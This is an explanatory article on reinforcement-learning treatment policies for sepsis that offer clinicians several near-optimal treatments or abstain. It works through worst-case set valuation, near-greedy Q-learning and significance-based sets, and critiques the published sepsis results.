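# Learned treatment policies for sepsis and intensive care that offer several options or abstain

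## What does it mean for a treatment policy to offer several options or none?

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each condition a patient may be in. Researchers can learn such a rule from hospital records by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the situation for the next. The learned policy usually recommends exactly one treatment for every condition, including conditions for which the records contain little evidence. A set-valued policy instead returns one or more acceptable treatments, from which the clinician chooses. A policy with abstention (here also called deferral) sometimes gives no recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician.

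Much of this work concerns sepsis. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says sepsis is the recurring benchmark because its treatment is sequential, its outcomes are grave and large collections of records are available to researchers.

### The decision at the bedside

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. The current international guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Blood pressure often falls, so the organs get too little blood. Clinicians respond with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. When fluids alone no longer keep blood pressure up, the patient is in septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) reports a hospital mortality of over 40% for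 septic shock.

Too much fluid or too high a dose of vasopressors can harm the patient. Excess fluid can prolong mechanical ventilation and worsen kidney injury. In one large trial, patients whose doctors used vasopressors to reach a higher blood pressure had more atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart rhythm. The guidelines suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours (2.1 litres for someone of 70 kg), then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. The evidence is of low certainty for the fluid volume and very low certainty for giving fluid before vasopressors. When to start vasopressors is still disputed. The multicentre CLOVERS trial found no difference in 90-day mortality between starting early and starting late, and five more trials were under way when the guidelines were published. Clinicians therefore have to decide repeatedly over the first days how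 much of each treatment to give, with little firm guidance.

### From records to a policy

Reinforcement learning describes this problem with a few terms, which Li (2019) defines for the general case in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*. A state is a summary of the patient's condition at one decision time. An action is the treatment choice for the next interval. A reward is a number that scores what happens, and in sepsis research it usually comes only at the end, positive for survival and negative for death. The value of a state is the total reward expected from then on under a given policy. A Q-value is the total reward expected after taking a particular action in that state and then following the policy. If the Q-values are right, the best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

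Researchers have to learn treatment policies offline, from a fixed set of records, because they can't let a program try bad treatments on patients the way it can try bad moves in a game. The behaviour policy is the way clinicians chose treatments in those records. It limits what researchers can learn, because the records contain no outcomes for a treatment in situations where clinicians never gave it.

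The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). It was built from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in a Boston database, with each stay cut into four-hour blocks. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports that each block was assigned to one of 750 states by similarity. For each state, the policy picked one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. Much later work has kept this 5 × 5 grid. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) used it too, but moved the fluid boundaries to 500 mL, 1 litre and 2 litres after a critical care physician advised on which volumes matter in practice.

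Clinicians use that grid very unevenly. In the records used in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024), they gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. The 20 of 25 cells that include vasopressors therefore account for only about 15% of the decisions.

The AI Clinician's developers knew of the danger and barred rarely used actions. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states clinicians had chosen the suggested action more than 5% of the time. They offered this figure as reassurance, and it is somewhat reassuring, but 5% can mean few decisions. With about 14 blocks per patient, an average state holds a little over 300 decisions, and 5% of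 those is about 16. In the other 237 states, clinicians had chosen the suggested action at most 5% of the time. The reply also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready as a medical device. It described the goal as narrowing the range of actions "to a more rational set of choices", although the policy itself returned a single action.

### Equally good, or unknown

The choice between treatments may be open either because several lead to about the same outcome or because nobody can tell which is better. These situations look alike at the bedside, but a treatment policy should give a different output for each.

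Tang and colleagues argued that when survival is the only reward, many actions will score nearly the same although they differ in ways that patients care about. Two doses may keep a patient alive equally well while the larger one has severe side effects, or a patient may prefer the less invasive of two treatments with similar prospects. Offering a set of near-equal actions lets people consider what the reward leaves out. Milani Fard and Pineau had introduced the idea of offering a set in 2008, in *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, because they thought that doctors would resist systems that left little room for their own judgement. They wanted the set to be as large as possible without including any action significantly worse than the best.

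Including an action in a set of this kind means claiming that it is good enough, so each included action needs supporting evidence. Both papers also define the set as non-empty, so a set-valued policy cannot abstain unless its designers add a separate rule. Returning all 25 actions would not count as abstaining either, because it would mean that all 25 are acceptable.

The 2026 sepsis guidelines illustrate the difference between offering several options and offering none. For patients whose circulation is still poor after the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. It based this on four trials with 3,320 patients, which gave a risk ratio for death of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). For minimally invasive monitors of the heart's output, the panel declared "insufficient evidence". Three trials with 225 patients gave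 a risk ratio of 0.92 (0.60 to 1.43). This point estimate is more favorable than the one for fluid, but the data are compatible with anything from 40% fewer deaths to 43% more.

Experts do not always distinguish between options that are equivalent and options with too little evidence to choose between them. The same panel suggests either invasive or non-invasive blood pressure monitoring, on evidence of very low certainty and over the objections of several members. After the panel had finished, a trial of 1,010 patients found the non-invasive strategy no worse (34.3% against 36.9% mortality at 28 days). "Either" would fit the evidence both before and after the trial, but for different reasons. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), lists another "either" of very low certainty, between norepinephrine and epinephrine as the first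 vasopressor when the heart is also failing. In 2025, a European panel declined to recommend for or against either liberal or restrictive fluids. Prescott and colleagues interpret this as the same judgement of equivalence as their own "either", but a clinician who reads only that there is no recommendation could hardly know that.

If a learned policy treats sparse data as evidence that options are equivalent, it lists a barely tried dose beside well-tried ones and endorses them equally. The opposite mistake, treating equivalence as a lack of evidence, keeps the clinician from learning that the gentler or cheaper treatment will probably work as well.

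### One state, five treatments

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that the records contain 756 decisions in one state, spread over five treatments as follows.

| Treatment | Estimated survival | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 400 |
| B | 0.82 | 260 |
| C | 0.80 | 90 |
| D | 0.86 | 6 |
| E | none | 0 |

The estimates come from a fitted model, so they need not equal a whole number of survivors divided by the number of cases. Their average, weighted by the number of cases, is 0.829, which is the expected survival rate if clinicians continue as before. Applying six rules to these estimates gives six different answers.

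| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Take the highest estimate | D |
| Keep everything within 5% of the best | D, A, B |
| The same, among treatments with at least 20 cases | A, B, C |
| Drop only what a test at the 5% level finds worse | A, B, C, D |
| Require 50 cases and an estimate above the clinicians' average | A |
| Require 500 cases and an estimate above the clinicians' average | Abstention |

The standard policy picks D based on six patients, and small groups easily produce extreme results. If the true survival under a treatment is 0.80, all six patients in a group of six will survive about a quarter of the time, whereas observed survival in a group of 400 will reach 0.86 less than once in 500 tries. A policy that picks the treatment with the highest observed survival therefore tends to pick treatments with few cases. Something like this seems to have happened in practice. In *Trajectory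 Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) reviewed a learned sepsis policy with clinicians and found a preference for high vasopressor doses that they thought might stem from small samples.

The 5% in the second rule is the near-optimality margin, which Tang and colleagues write as ζ (zeta): the largest fraction of the best attainable value that the policy may give up. For a single decision, the rule keeps action *a* in state *s* if

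Q(*s*, *a*) ≥ (1 − ζ) × the highest Q-value in *s*.

With D as the best treatment, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.817, which A and B meet and C does not. This set is better than D alone, but it still includes D, and D's value sets the threshold that excludes C. Requiring at least 20 cases removes D for lack of support, meaning that clinicians chose it too seldom in this state. A then becomes the best treatment, the threshold drops to 0.798, and C is included. The minimum has to be high enough, though. Tang and colleagues allowed any action that clinicians had taken at least five times in a state, so D, with six cases, would have passed.

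The scale of the reward also affects which options the policy offers. Sepsis studies commonly score survival as +100 and death as −100. On that scale, ignoring any discount for later rewards, D is worth 72 and A is worth 68. The same 5% margin now sets the cutoff at 68.4, so the policy offers only D.

The statistical test instead checks whether the data can distinguish the treatments at all. If we treat the estimates as simple proportions, the standard error is about 0.02 for A, 0.04 for C and 0.14 for D, and none of the differences among A, B, C and D is statistically significant. Taken literally, the rule would also keep E, because it has no data, so a usable version has to exclude untried treatments first.

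More data would affect the two kinds of set differently. If A and C each had about 710 cases and the same estimates as now, the test would drop C. The margin rule with its minimum of 20 would still return A, B and C, because it tolerates a small loss even when that loss is well established. A clinician who sees only a list of treatments can't tell whether it is long because the estimates are close, as with the margin rule, or only because there are few cases, as may be true with the test.

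The fifth rule compares each treatment with what clinicians already achieve. B and C fall below the average of 0.829 and D lacks support, so only A remains, although it exceeds the average by just 0.011, which is less than its standard error. If the minimum rises from 50 cases to 500, the policy abstains, though nothing about the patient or the treatments has changed. The clinician then never learns that A and B are close, even though the evidence for both is fairly good. Raising such a threshold reduces coverage, the share of decisions for which the policy gives any recommendation.

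Even a high case count in the table does not rule out bias from how doctors chose treatments. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the core problem of the field is that the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons the record only partly captures. For example, doctors may have kept treatment C for patients who looked worse than their charts suggested. Its lower survival would then reflect the patients' condition rather than the treatment, and having 9,000 cases instead of 90 would not correct the error.

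### When decisions follow one another

All the numbers so far are one-step values, calculated as if a single four-hour choice settled the patient's survival. Patients in the AI Clinician's data went through about 14 such choices on average, so the value of a treatment at noon depends on what the clinician does at four o'clock. If the policy offers a set of treatments at four o'clock too, that value depends on which one the clinician chooses.

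Tang and colleagues point out that keeping every action within 5% of the best Q-value does not guarantee near-optimality if the Q-values assume that all later choices will be the best ones, because the later choices will also come from sets. A clinician who gave up 5% of the attainable value at each of 14 steps would end with 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49%, of it. This worst case is unlikely, but a guarantee has to cover it, so Milani Fard and Pineau value a set by its worst permitted action, at this step and at every later one.

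The paper's own example shows how this limits the choices a policy can offer. Applied to a patient, it has three states in a row. In each of the first two, the alternative action loses 3 points. In the third, the best action earns 100 points and the alternative earns 99. The best possible total is 100, so a 5% margin requires at least 95. If the policy offers the alternative only in the third state, the worst-case total is 99. Offering it in one earlier state as well lowers that to 96, which still passes, but offering it in all three lowers it to 93, which fails. The policy can offer a choice in the first state or the second, but not both, and the margin does not determine which. Whether a treatment can be offered at noon therefore depends on what the policy will offer later, and a calculation on a single state, like the one for A to E, cannot determine it.

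Longer sequences of decisions also leave less evidence for evaluating a policy. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used. It relies mainly on patients whose clinicians acted as the policy would have, and the number of these patients falls with each additional four-hour block.

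## How is a set of nearly equally good treatments computed?

Milani Fard and Pineau value a set of treatments by the worst one in it, because nobody knows in advance which one the clinician will pick. Tang and colleagues kept this worst-case value and made it feasible to compute for a problem as large as sepsis.

### Valuing a set by its worst choice

The definition appears in full in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2011). Write W(*s*, *a*) for the worst-case Q-value of action *a* in state *s*, and W(*s*) for the worst-case value of the state itself. Then

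W(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the average of W(*s*′) over the possible next states *s*′,

W(*s*) = the lowest W(*s*, *a*) among the actions offered in *s*.

Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The formula for the best attainable value, B(*s*), is the same except that it takes the highest Q-value in each state instead of the lowest. A set-valued policy respects the near-optimality margin ζ if

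W(*s*) ≥ (1 − ζ) × B(*s*) in every state.

It is easy to check whether a given policy passes. Milani Fard and Pineau reverse the sign of every reward and run a standard algorithm for finding the best policy, restricted to the permitted actions. Because the signs are reversed, the algorithm finds the most harmful policy that the sets allow, and the value of that policy measures the worst case.

The resulting guarantee holds whatever the clinician's reasons for choosing, but fewer treatments fit within the margin. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) builds sets for single decisions from confidence bounds instead of a margin. It estimates a set's value by assuming that the clinician either picks from it at random or follows the habits in the records. This estimate is probably closer to what would happen, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a clinician with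 other habits.

### The search for the largest set

Choosing the sets is much harder than checking them. An extra option in one state can only lower the worst-case value there, and it may also lower the value of every earlier state that leads to it. Adding an option in one state can therefore leave too little margin to add one in another. In the three-state example above, the policy could offer a choice in the first state or the second but not in both. Milani Fard and Pineau look for the policy that permits the most actions in total.

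They state this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has a variable that is 1 if the policy permits the action in that state and 0 otherwise, and each state has a variable for its worst-case value. That value must be at least 1 − ζ times the state's best possible value, and it may not exceed the worst-case Q-value of any action permitted there. A large constant switches off the Q-value constraint for forbidden actions. The policy must also permit at least one action in every state. The solver maximizes the number of permitted state-action pairs.

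The total count ignores how the options are spread across states. With ten states, a policy that offers ten treatments in one state and one in each of the others scores 19. A policy that offers two treatments in each of eight states and one in each of the other two scores 18, although it gives the clinician a choice far more often. Milani Fard and Pineau mention that adding up the logarithms of the set sizes could remedy this, but they kept the plain count because it is easier to optimize.

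The larger difficulty is the running time, which can double with every additional pair of state and action. Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that the problem was NP-complete but had no proof. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) proved in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that a closely related problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. In their problem, the controller must satisfy a requirement whichever permitted action it takes, and the aim is to forbid as little as possible.

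Milani Fard and Pineau also wrote a search algorithm that is often faster. It starts from a small policy that is guaranteed to stay within the margin, adds one action at a time and recalculates the worst case. When an addition exceeds the margin, the algorithm drops that whole branch of the search, since adding more actions can't bring the worst case back within the margin. They tested it on data from a trial of sequential treatments for depression with more than 4,000 patients. Each state combined one of four symptom score ranges with one of four treatment steps. With 19 treatments, this made 304 state-action pairs, too many for the mixed-integer program. The search took 3.5 seconds with a margin of 1% and 118.7 seconds with a margin of 2%. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second step, the output grew from cognitive therapy alone to a list of four treatments. A sepsis problem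 with 750 states and 25 actions has up to 18,750 pairs, about 60 times as many.

Milani Fard and Pineau used a web game to test whether people benefit from such sets, because they could not recruit physicians. Players had ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as possible, and for some players the game highlighted the words suggested by a set-valued policy. For the target "marriage", players with hints reached 2.63 pages on average, against 1.94 for players without hints and 1.88 for the computer alone. The hints made a statistically significant difference for three of the four targets with enough data. The exception was "animal", where the computer alone did worse than unaided people. No group saw only the single best suggestion, so the experiment does not show whether a set helps more than one recommendation.

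### Why a margin on ordinary Q-values fails

Tang and colleagues wanted to learn the sets from recorded patient stays without first building a model of how patients move from state to state. Keeping every action within 5% of the best ordinary Q-value fails because the losses compound. The patient data in their sepsis study run from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it, which makes up to 18 four-hour blocks. Losing 5% in each block could leave only about 40% of the best achievable value (0.95^18 ≈ 0.40).

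For example, if the best attainable value at the start is 80, an action with a Q-value of 76 passes the test. If the clinician takes another such action in every later block, the expected value falls to 72.2, then to 68.6, and to about 32 after 18 blocks.

Shrinking the margin would make the shortcut safe but leave hardly any options. If 18 blocks share a total loss of 5% equally, each can lose only about 0.28%. Tang and colleagues also analyze a margin measured in points instead of percentages. They prove that if every offered action is within ε points of the best, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), however long the stay. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 100 × ε. Keeping the total loss to 5 points on a scale from −100 to +100 would then require a margin of 0.05 points per decision, or 0.025 percentage points of survival, which is too small a difference to estimate from hospital records.

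They tested the shortcut in a simulation in which a character has to cross a frozen lake without falling in. For margins below 4%, the shortcut broke the promised limit in the worst case, and its sets were only slightly larger than those from Tang and colleagues' method.

Another approach is to treat every possible set of treatments as a single action and use ordinary reinforcement learning to pick the best one. With 25 treatments there are 33,554,431 non-empty sets, but the main obstacle is that a set is worth only as much as its worst member, so it can never be worth more than its best member offered alone. Maximizing value therefore never requires offering a choice. To offer one, the program needs a separate rule that accepts some loss of value.

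### Two rules that respect the margin

The conservative rule, which goes back to Milani Fard and Pineau, assumes that all later decisions together will use up the whole margin. It keeps an action if

*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (1 − ζ) × the average of B(*s*′) ≥ (1 − ζ) × B(*s*).

This rule is simple to calculate once the best values are known, and it stays within the margin in any problem with non-negative rewards. How much choice it leaves depends on when the rewards arrive. In sepsis research they usually arrive only at the end of the stay, so *r* is zero for every earlier decision. The factor (1 − ζ) then appears on both sides and cancels, and an action passes only if it ties exactly with the best one. A doctor would therefore see the same recommendations with a margin of 5% or 20% until the last block. In the frozen-lake simulation, where nearly all the reward comes at the goal, the conservative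 rule produced no alternatives.

Tang and colleagues therefore proposed a near-greedy rule, which replaces the pessimistic guess about the future with the worst-case value of the sets that the policy will really offer:

keep *a* if W(*s*, *a*) ≥ (1 − ζ) × B(*s*).

If the later sets use less than the full margin, the policy can use the remainder for the present set. This rule is circular because the present set depends on later sets, but the sets can still be computed if a patient can never return to an earlier state. Such a problem is called acyclic, and the calculation can start at the last decision and work backwards.

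In the three-state example with a 5% margin, each state needs a worst-case value of at least 95. In the third state, the two actions are worth 100 and 99, so the policy offers both and the worst case is 99. In the second state, the better action is worth 99 and the alternative 96, so the policy again offers both and the worst case is 96. In the first state, the better action is worth 96 and the alternative 93, so the policy offers only the better action.

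The margin alone did not determine whether the first or the second state should offer a choice of treatments. The near-greedy rule allocates the margin to later decisions first and leaves the remainder for earlier ones. In an acyclic model of sepsis, this could restrict choice in the first hours of treatment to preserve it for later hours, although there is no clinical reason to favor that order.

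Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one near-greedy policy exists if the problem is acyclic and no reward is negative. The argument again works backwards. Suppose that all later states respect the margin, so that W(*s*′) ≥ (1 − ζ) × B(*s*′). Writing Q(*s*, *a*) for the ordinary Q-value, which assumes the best choices later on, we get

W(*s*, *a*) ≥ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (1 − ζ) × the average of B(*s*′) = ζ × *r*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − ζ) × Q(*s*, *a*).

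If the reward is not negative, the right-hand side is at least (1 − ζ) × Q(*s*, *a*). For the best action, Q(*s*, *a*) equals B(*s*), so the best action always passes and the set is never empty. Every other action in the set must pass the same test, so the margin also holds at this state. If the reward is negative, the term ζ × *r* lowers the right-hand side, and even the best action may fail.

Cycles cause a different kind of failure, in which no set of actions satisfies the rule. Tang and colleagues give a small example. In one state, the action "right" ends the episode with a reward of 1, and "left" leads to a neighboring state from which the only sensible move is back. The discount factor is 0.9 and the margin is 20%. If the policy does not offer "left", going left once only delays the reward briefly. "Left" is then worth 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.80, so the rule requires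 the policy to offer it. But once the policy offers "left", the worst-case clinician goes back and forth forever and never collects the reward. "Left" is then worth 0, so the rule requires the policy to withdraw it.

### Learning the sets from records

The learning procedure is a small change to Q-learning, a standard method that improves its Q-values one recorded step at a time. The procedure first runs ordinary Q-learning to estimate the best value B(*s*) for every state, then repeats the following steps.

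1. Take one recorded step: a state, the action the clinician chose, the reward and the next state.
2. In the next state, form a temporary set of all actions whose current worst-case estimates reach (1 − ζ) × B.
3. If the set has members, take the lowest estimate in it. If it is empty, take the highest estimate among all actions, as ordinary Q-learning does.
4. Multiply that number by γ, add the reward, and move the estimate for the recorded action a little way towards the result.

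For example, suppose the next state has a best value of 80 and three actions with current estimates of 79, 77 and 70. With a 5% margin, the threshold is 76, so the temporary set contains the actions estimated at 79 and 77. The procedure computes its target from 77, the lower estimate in the set, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use 79. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target is 0.99 × 77 ≈ 76.2. If the current estimate for the recorded action is 70 and the step size is 0.1, the new estimate is about 70.6.

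Tang and colleagues prove that, for acyclic problems with non-negative rewards, the estimates converge to the unique near-greedy policy if every state-action pair keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. This guarantee assumes unlimited experience. Replaying the same hospital records, however often, yields at best the correct answer for those records, which also reflects their chance outcomes. If a few patients who survived by chance have inflated the best value of a state, the threshold for all other treatments in that state is too high, and the worst-case calculation cannot reveal the error.

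On small test problems, the method came close to the exact solution. On an acyclic chain of five states, its sets were as large as those from the mixed-integer program or smaller by an average of a quarter of an action per state. On a chain that also allowed steps back, it matched the mixed-integer program for margins up to 10% but did not converge at 20%. More generally, it became unstable when the margin was large or the discount factor was close to 1.

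### The sepsis test

Tang and colleagues then applied the method to 20,940 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Of these, 2,883 died in the hospital. They defined 750 states by clustering 48 measurements, and let the policy choose only actions that clinicians had taken at least five times in that state. The reward was +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 at every earlier step, with a discount factor of 0.99.

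The theorem does not cover this setting because death has a negative reward and a patient can return to one of the 750 clusters or stay in it for several blocks. Tang and colleagues suggest adding time to the description of the state, which would make the problem acyclic. However, the training set holds only roughly 210,000 decisions, or about 280 per state. Splitting each state by the 18 time blocks would leave about 16 decisions per state, and few actions would still reach the minimum of five.

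There is also limited evidence that the calculation converged. Tang and colleagues report that the estimates leveled off during a million training episodes, but they also shrank the step size exponentially to help convergence. Shrinking it this fast makes almost any estimates level off, whether or not they have reached a solution.

With a 5% margin, half of the states got more than one treatment. Tang and colleagues estimated how patients would fare with a doubly robust estimator, which corrects a fitted model's predictions using reweighted patient records, and with a weighted version that is usually less variable. The patients' recorded outcomes under their own clinicians had an average value of 73.1.

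| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with a 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

Tang and colleagues describe the loss as about 5–8%, close to the chosen margin. The figures in the table give a loss of 8.0% with the doubly robust estimator, which is above the margin, and 2.7% with the weighted one, which is below it. For the sets, the two estimators differ by 5.4 points, about as much as the loss they are supposed to measure.

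Neither figure measures the worst case. The evaluated policy spread 99% of the probability over the treatments in the set and 1% over the rest, so that most test patients could contribute to the estimate. A clinician who always picked the worst option would do no better than this mixture, and probably worse. If the doubly robust figure is right, the sets probably break the 5% limit.

The improvement over clinicians also looks too large. Ignoring the discount, the clinicians' value of 73.1 corresponds to 86.6% survival and the learned policy's value of 91.6 to 95.8%. Changing only the doses of fluids and vasopressors would therefore cut mortality from about 13% to about 4%. The trials behind the sepsis guidelines compared quite different fluid and vasopressor strategies and found little or no difference in deaths, so most of the apparent gain is more likely to come from errors in the estimates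 than from better treatment.

Many of the groupings make clinical sense. The method often grouped similar fluid volumes given without vasopressors, and similar vasopressor doses given with a low fluid volume. Some sets skipped intermediate doses, partly because clinicians had used those doses too rarely.

Oddly, in some states the policy treated the highest doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues, one of whom is a critical care physician, suggest that these patients may be so ill that both choices lead to a similar outcome. But under the reward scale, a state has a negative value if more than half of its patients are likely to die even under the best treatment, and the method then falls back to a single action. The explanation is therefore hard to accept for the very sickest patients, because these pairs must come from states with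 a predicted survival of at least 50% under the best treatment.

Small samples could also produce such a pair, because an action needed only five cases to qualify. Whatever the cause, a doctor who sees "everything" and "nothing" on the same short list may well stop trusting it.

### Why sicker patients got fewer options

Tang and colleagues divided the states into four groups by their best attainable value. The healthier groups had more treatments per set than the sicker ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. That is plausible, but the way the margin is calculated would produce the same pattern even if the choice of treatment mattered equally in all four groups.

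With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a survival probability of *p* has a value of 200*p* − 100, ignoring the discount. The margin is a percentage of this value, so it approaches zero as survival approaches 50%. The table compares the loss in survival probability that a 5% margin allows under these rewards and under rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| Survival under the best treatment | Value (±100) | Allowed loss, rewards ±100 | Allowed loss, rewards 1 and 0 |
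|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 2.25 points | 4.75 points |
| 80% | 60 | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 20 | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 0 | none | 2.5 points |
| 40% | −20 | single action only | 2 points |

Suppose the survival probabilities under two treatments differ by one percentage point in every state. On the ±100 scale, the policy offers both treatments to patients with a 95% chance of survival but only the better one to patients with a 60% chance. On the 0 to 1 scale, it offers both to every patient in the table.

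Tang and colleagues deliberately chose a percentage margin so that sicker patients would get a tighter limit. They argued that a loss acceptable for a fairly healthy patient could be devastating for a sick one. The ±100 scale tightens the limit much more than is needed for this. As the chance of survival falls from 95% to 60%, the allowed loss shrinks by more than three quarters on that scale, compared with about a third on the other.

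Both explanations may be partly right, and the set sizes alone are not enough to tell them apart. Repeating the analysis with rewards of 1 and 0 would help. Without discounting, this change keeps the ranking of all policies the same, and it removes the negative values that prevent the theorem from applying to the sepsis test.

### Near-equivalent Q-learning

*Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh and Moodie, 2026) starts from backward Q-learning, which statisticians use to estimate sequential treatment policies from completed trials or patient records. This method fits a regression for the last decision, then one for the decision before it, and so on back to the first. Each regression is fitted to the outcome expected for each patient if all later treatments are the best ones.

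Their method changes the margin so that it also works for negative values. An action passes if its estimate is at least

the highest Q-value − ε × the absolute size of the highest Q-value,

where ε plays the role of ζ. In a state with a best value of −20 and a 5% margin, the threshold is −21, so an action at −20.5 passes. Under the rule that Tang and colleagues used, the threshold would have been −19, above even the best action.

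This fixes the sign of the allowed loss but not its scale. With sepsis rewards of ±100, the allowed loss would still shrink to zero at a 50% chance of survival and then grow again as patients got sicker, reaching 2 percentage points at a 10% chance. There is no obvious clinical reason for this pattern. Yazzourh and Moodie did not apply the method to sepsis, and rewards of 1 and 0 would avoid the problem here too.

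A bigger change is that the method applies the margin only once, to the treatments at the last stage. For each patient, it ranks the final treatments that pass from best to worst. If the longest list has four treatments, the method runs four versions of the calculation, each working back from the last stage to the first. The first version assumes every patient receives their best final treatment, the second assumes their second best, and so on. When a patient's list runs out, the remaining versions use that patient's best treatment. At all earlier stages, each version chooses the treatment it estimates to be best. The output is therefore a handful of complete strategies, whereas the method of Tang and colleagues returns a set of treatments for each state.

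Yazzourh and Moodie considered applying the margin at every stage but rejected this because the number of strategies would grow too fast. Three options at each of 18 decisions make about 387 million sequences. The worst-case calculation avoids this problem because it passes back only one number per state, however many options the state offers. It also limits the loss for a clinician who takes the cautious option in one block and the aggressive one in the next. Yazzourh and Moodie prove no such limit for a clinician who switches between their strategies.

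They tested the method only on simulated patients. In a simulation with one decision between two treatments, they offered both whenever the estimated difference between them was small. Most of the patients for whom the ordinary method picked the wrong treatment were among those offered both. This is encouraging because a single recommendation was most likely to be wrong for the patients who were given a choice. These patients also had the least to lose from a wrong choice.

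The other simulation covered six months of chemotherapy, with 500 patients for training and 5,000 for testing. Even with a margin of 90%, the alternative strategies gave almost the same results as the best one, and all of them beat every fixed dose. Yazzourh and Moodie conclude that many strategies are nearly optimal here. But a simpler explanation is that the versions of the method differ only in what they assume about the last treatment and optimize everything before it, so they had little room to diverge.

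The study compares the new method with ordinary Q-learning and fixed doses but not with the method of Tang and colleagues, which it classifies as online learning and therefore unsuitable for existing patient data. That classification is questionable, because Tang and colleagues trained their sepsis policy entirely on recorded stays. No one has yet shown how the two methods differ on the same patients.

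Yazzourh and Moodie also discuss how to choose the margin. Doctors could set it according to the loss they consider acceptable, or researchers could set it so that a fixed share of patients gets more than one option. The margin could instead match the typical error of the estimates, so that treatments count as near-optimal when the data don't show which is better. The list would then also include treatments that too few patients have received for anyone to judge.

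## How does statistical confidence decide which treatments are offered?

A rule based on statistical confidence offers every treatment unless there is strong evidence that it is worse than the best one. The margin rules instead offer a treatment if its value is close enough to the best attainable value. The confidence rule doesn't require anyone to decide how large a loss is acceptable, but the number of treatments it offers depends on the amount of data as well as on the treatments themselves.

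### "Not shown worse" and "nearly as good"

Marrero (2022), in *Simulation-Based Sets of Similar-Performing Actions in Finite Markov Decision Process Models*, draws this contrast explicitly. Milani Fard and Pineau measure closeness in units of value, whereas Marrero measures it by statistical significance. The method takes the drugs that a guideline recommends for high blood pressure and simulates ten yearly treatment decisions. In each year and state, it compares the recommended treatment with every alternative and keeps an alternative if

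size of the estimated difference ≤ *d* × √((*v*₁ + *v*₂) / *N*).

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the simulated results under the two treatments, *N* is the number of simulated results for each, and *d* is a cutoff adjusted for the many comparisons. Quadrupling *N* halves the permitted difference, so running enough simulations would leave only exact ties on the list. The test is also two-sided, so it drops treatments that are significantly better than the guideline's as well as those that are significantly worse.

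A treatment is "not shown worse" if the confidence interval for its loss compared with the best treatment includes zero. There is good evidence that it is "nearly as good" only if the whole interval lies below the largest acceptable loss. Statisticians check the same condition in a non-inferiority trial. The invented cases below use an acceptable loss of 5 percentage points of survival.

| Evidence | Estimated loss (interval) | Not shown worse | Nearly as good |
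|---|---|---|---|
| Many cases, tiny loss | 1 point (−1 to 3) | yes | yes |
| Few cases | 1 point (−20 to 22) | yes | no |
| Very many cases, small loss | 3 points (2 to 4) | no | yes |
| Many cases, large loss | 10 points (6 to 14) | no | no |

A significance rule offers the treatment in the second row, although it might lead to the death of one patient in five. It withholds the treatment in the third row, which a clinician might well prefer for a patient prone to side effects. A margin rule that uses only the estimates would offer the treatments in the first three rows.

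### Accepted, rejected and unobserved treatments

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, used significance testing on data from the MIMIC-III database to build sets of treatment options. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays with 335,703 recorded four-hour steps and grouped the patients' conditions into 200 states. Each of their 30 actions combines one of five fluid levels with one of six vasopressor levels. Giving no vasopressor is a separate level because starting the drug is an important clinical decision. Discharge scored +1 and death −1.

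They measured the uncertainty of the Q-values with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by resampling the existing data. They drew patients at random from the records, allowing repeats, and relearned all the Q-values from the resampled data. They did this 100 times, so every action that occurs in a state has about 100 Q-values. This was practical because there are only 6,000 state-action pairs and each run took a few minutes. Studies with large neural networks sometimes use only five resamples.

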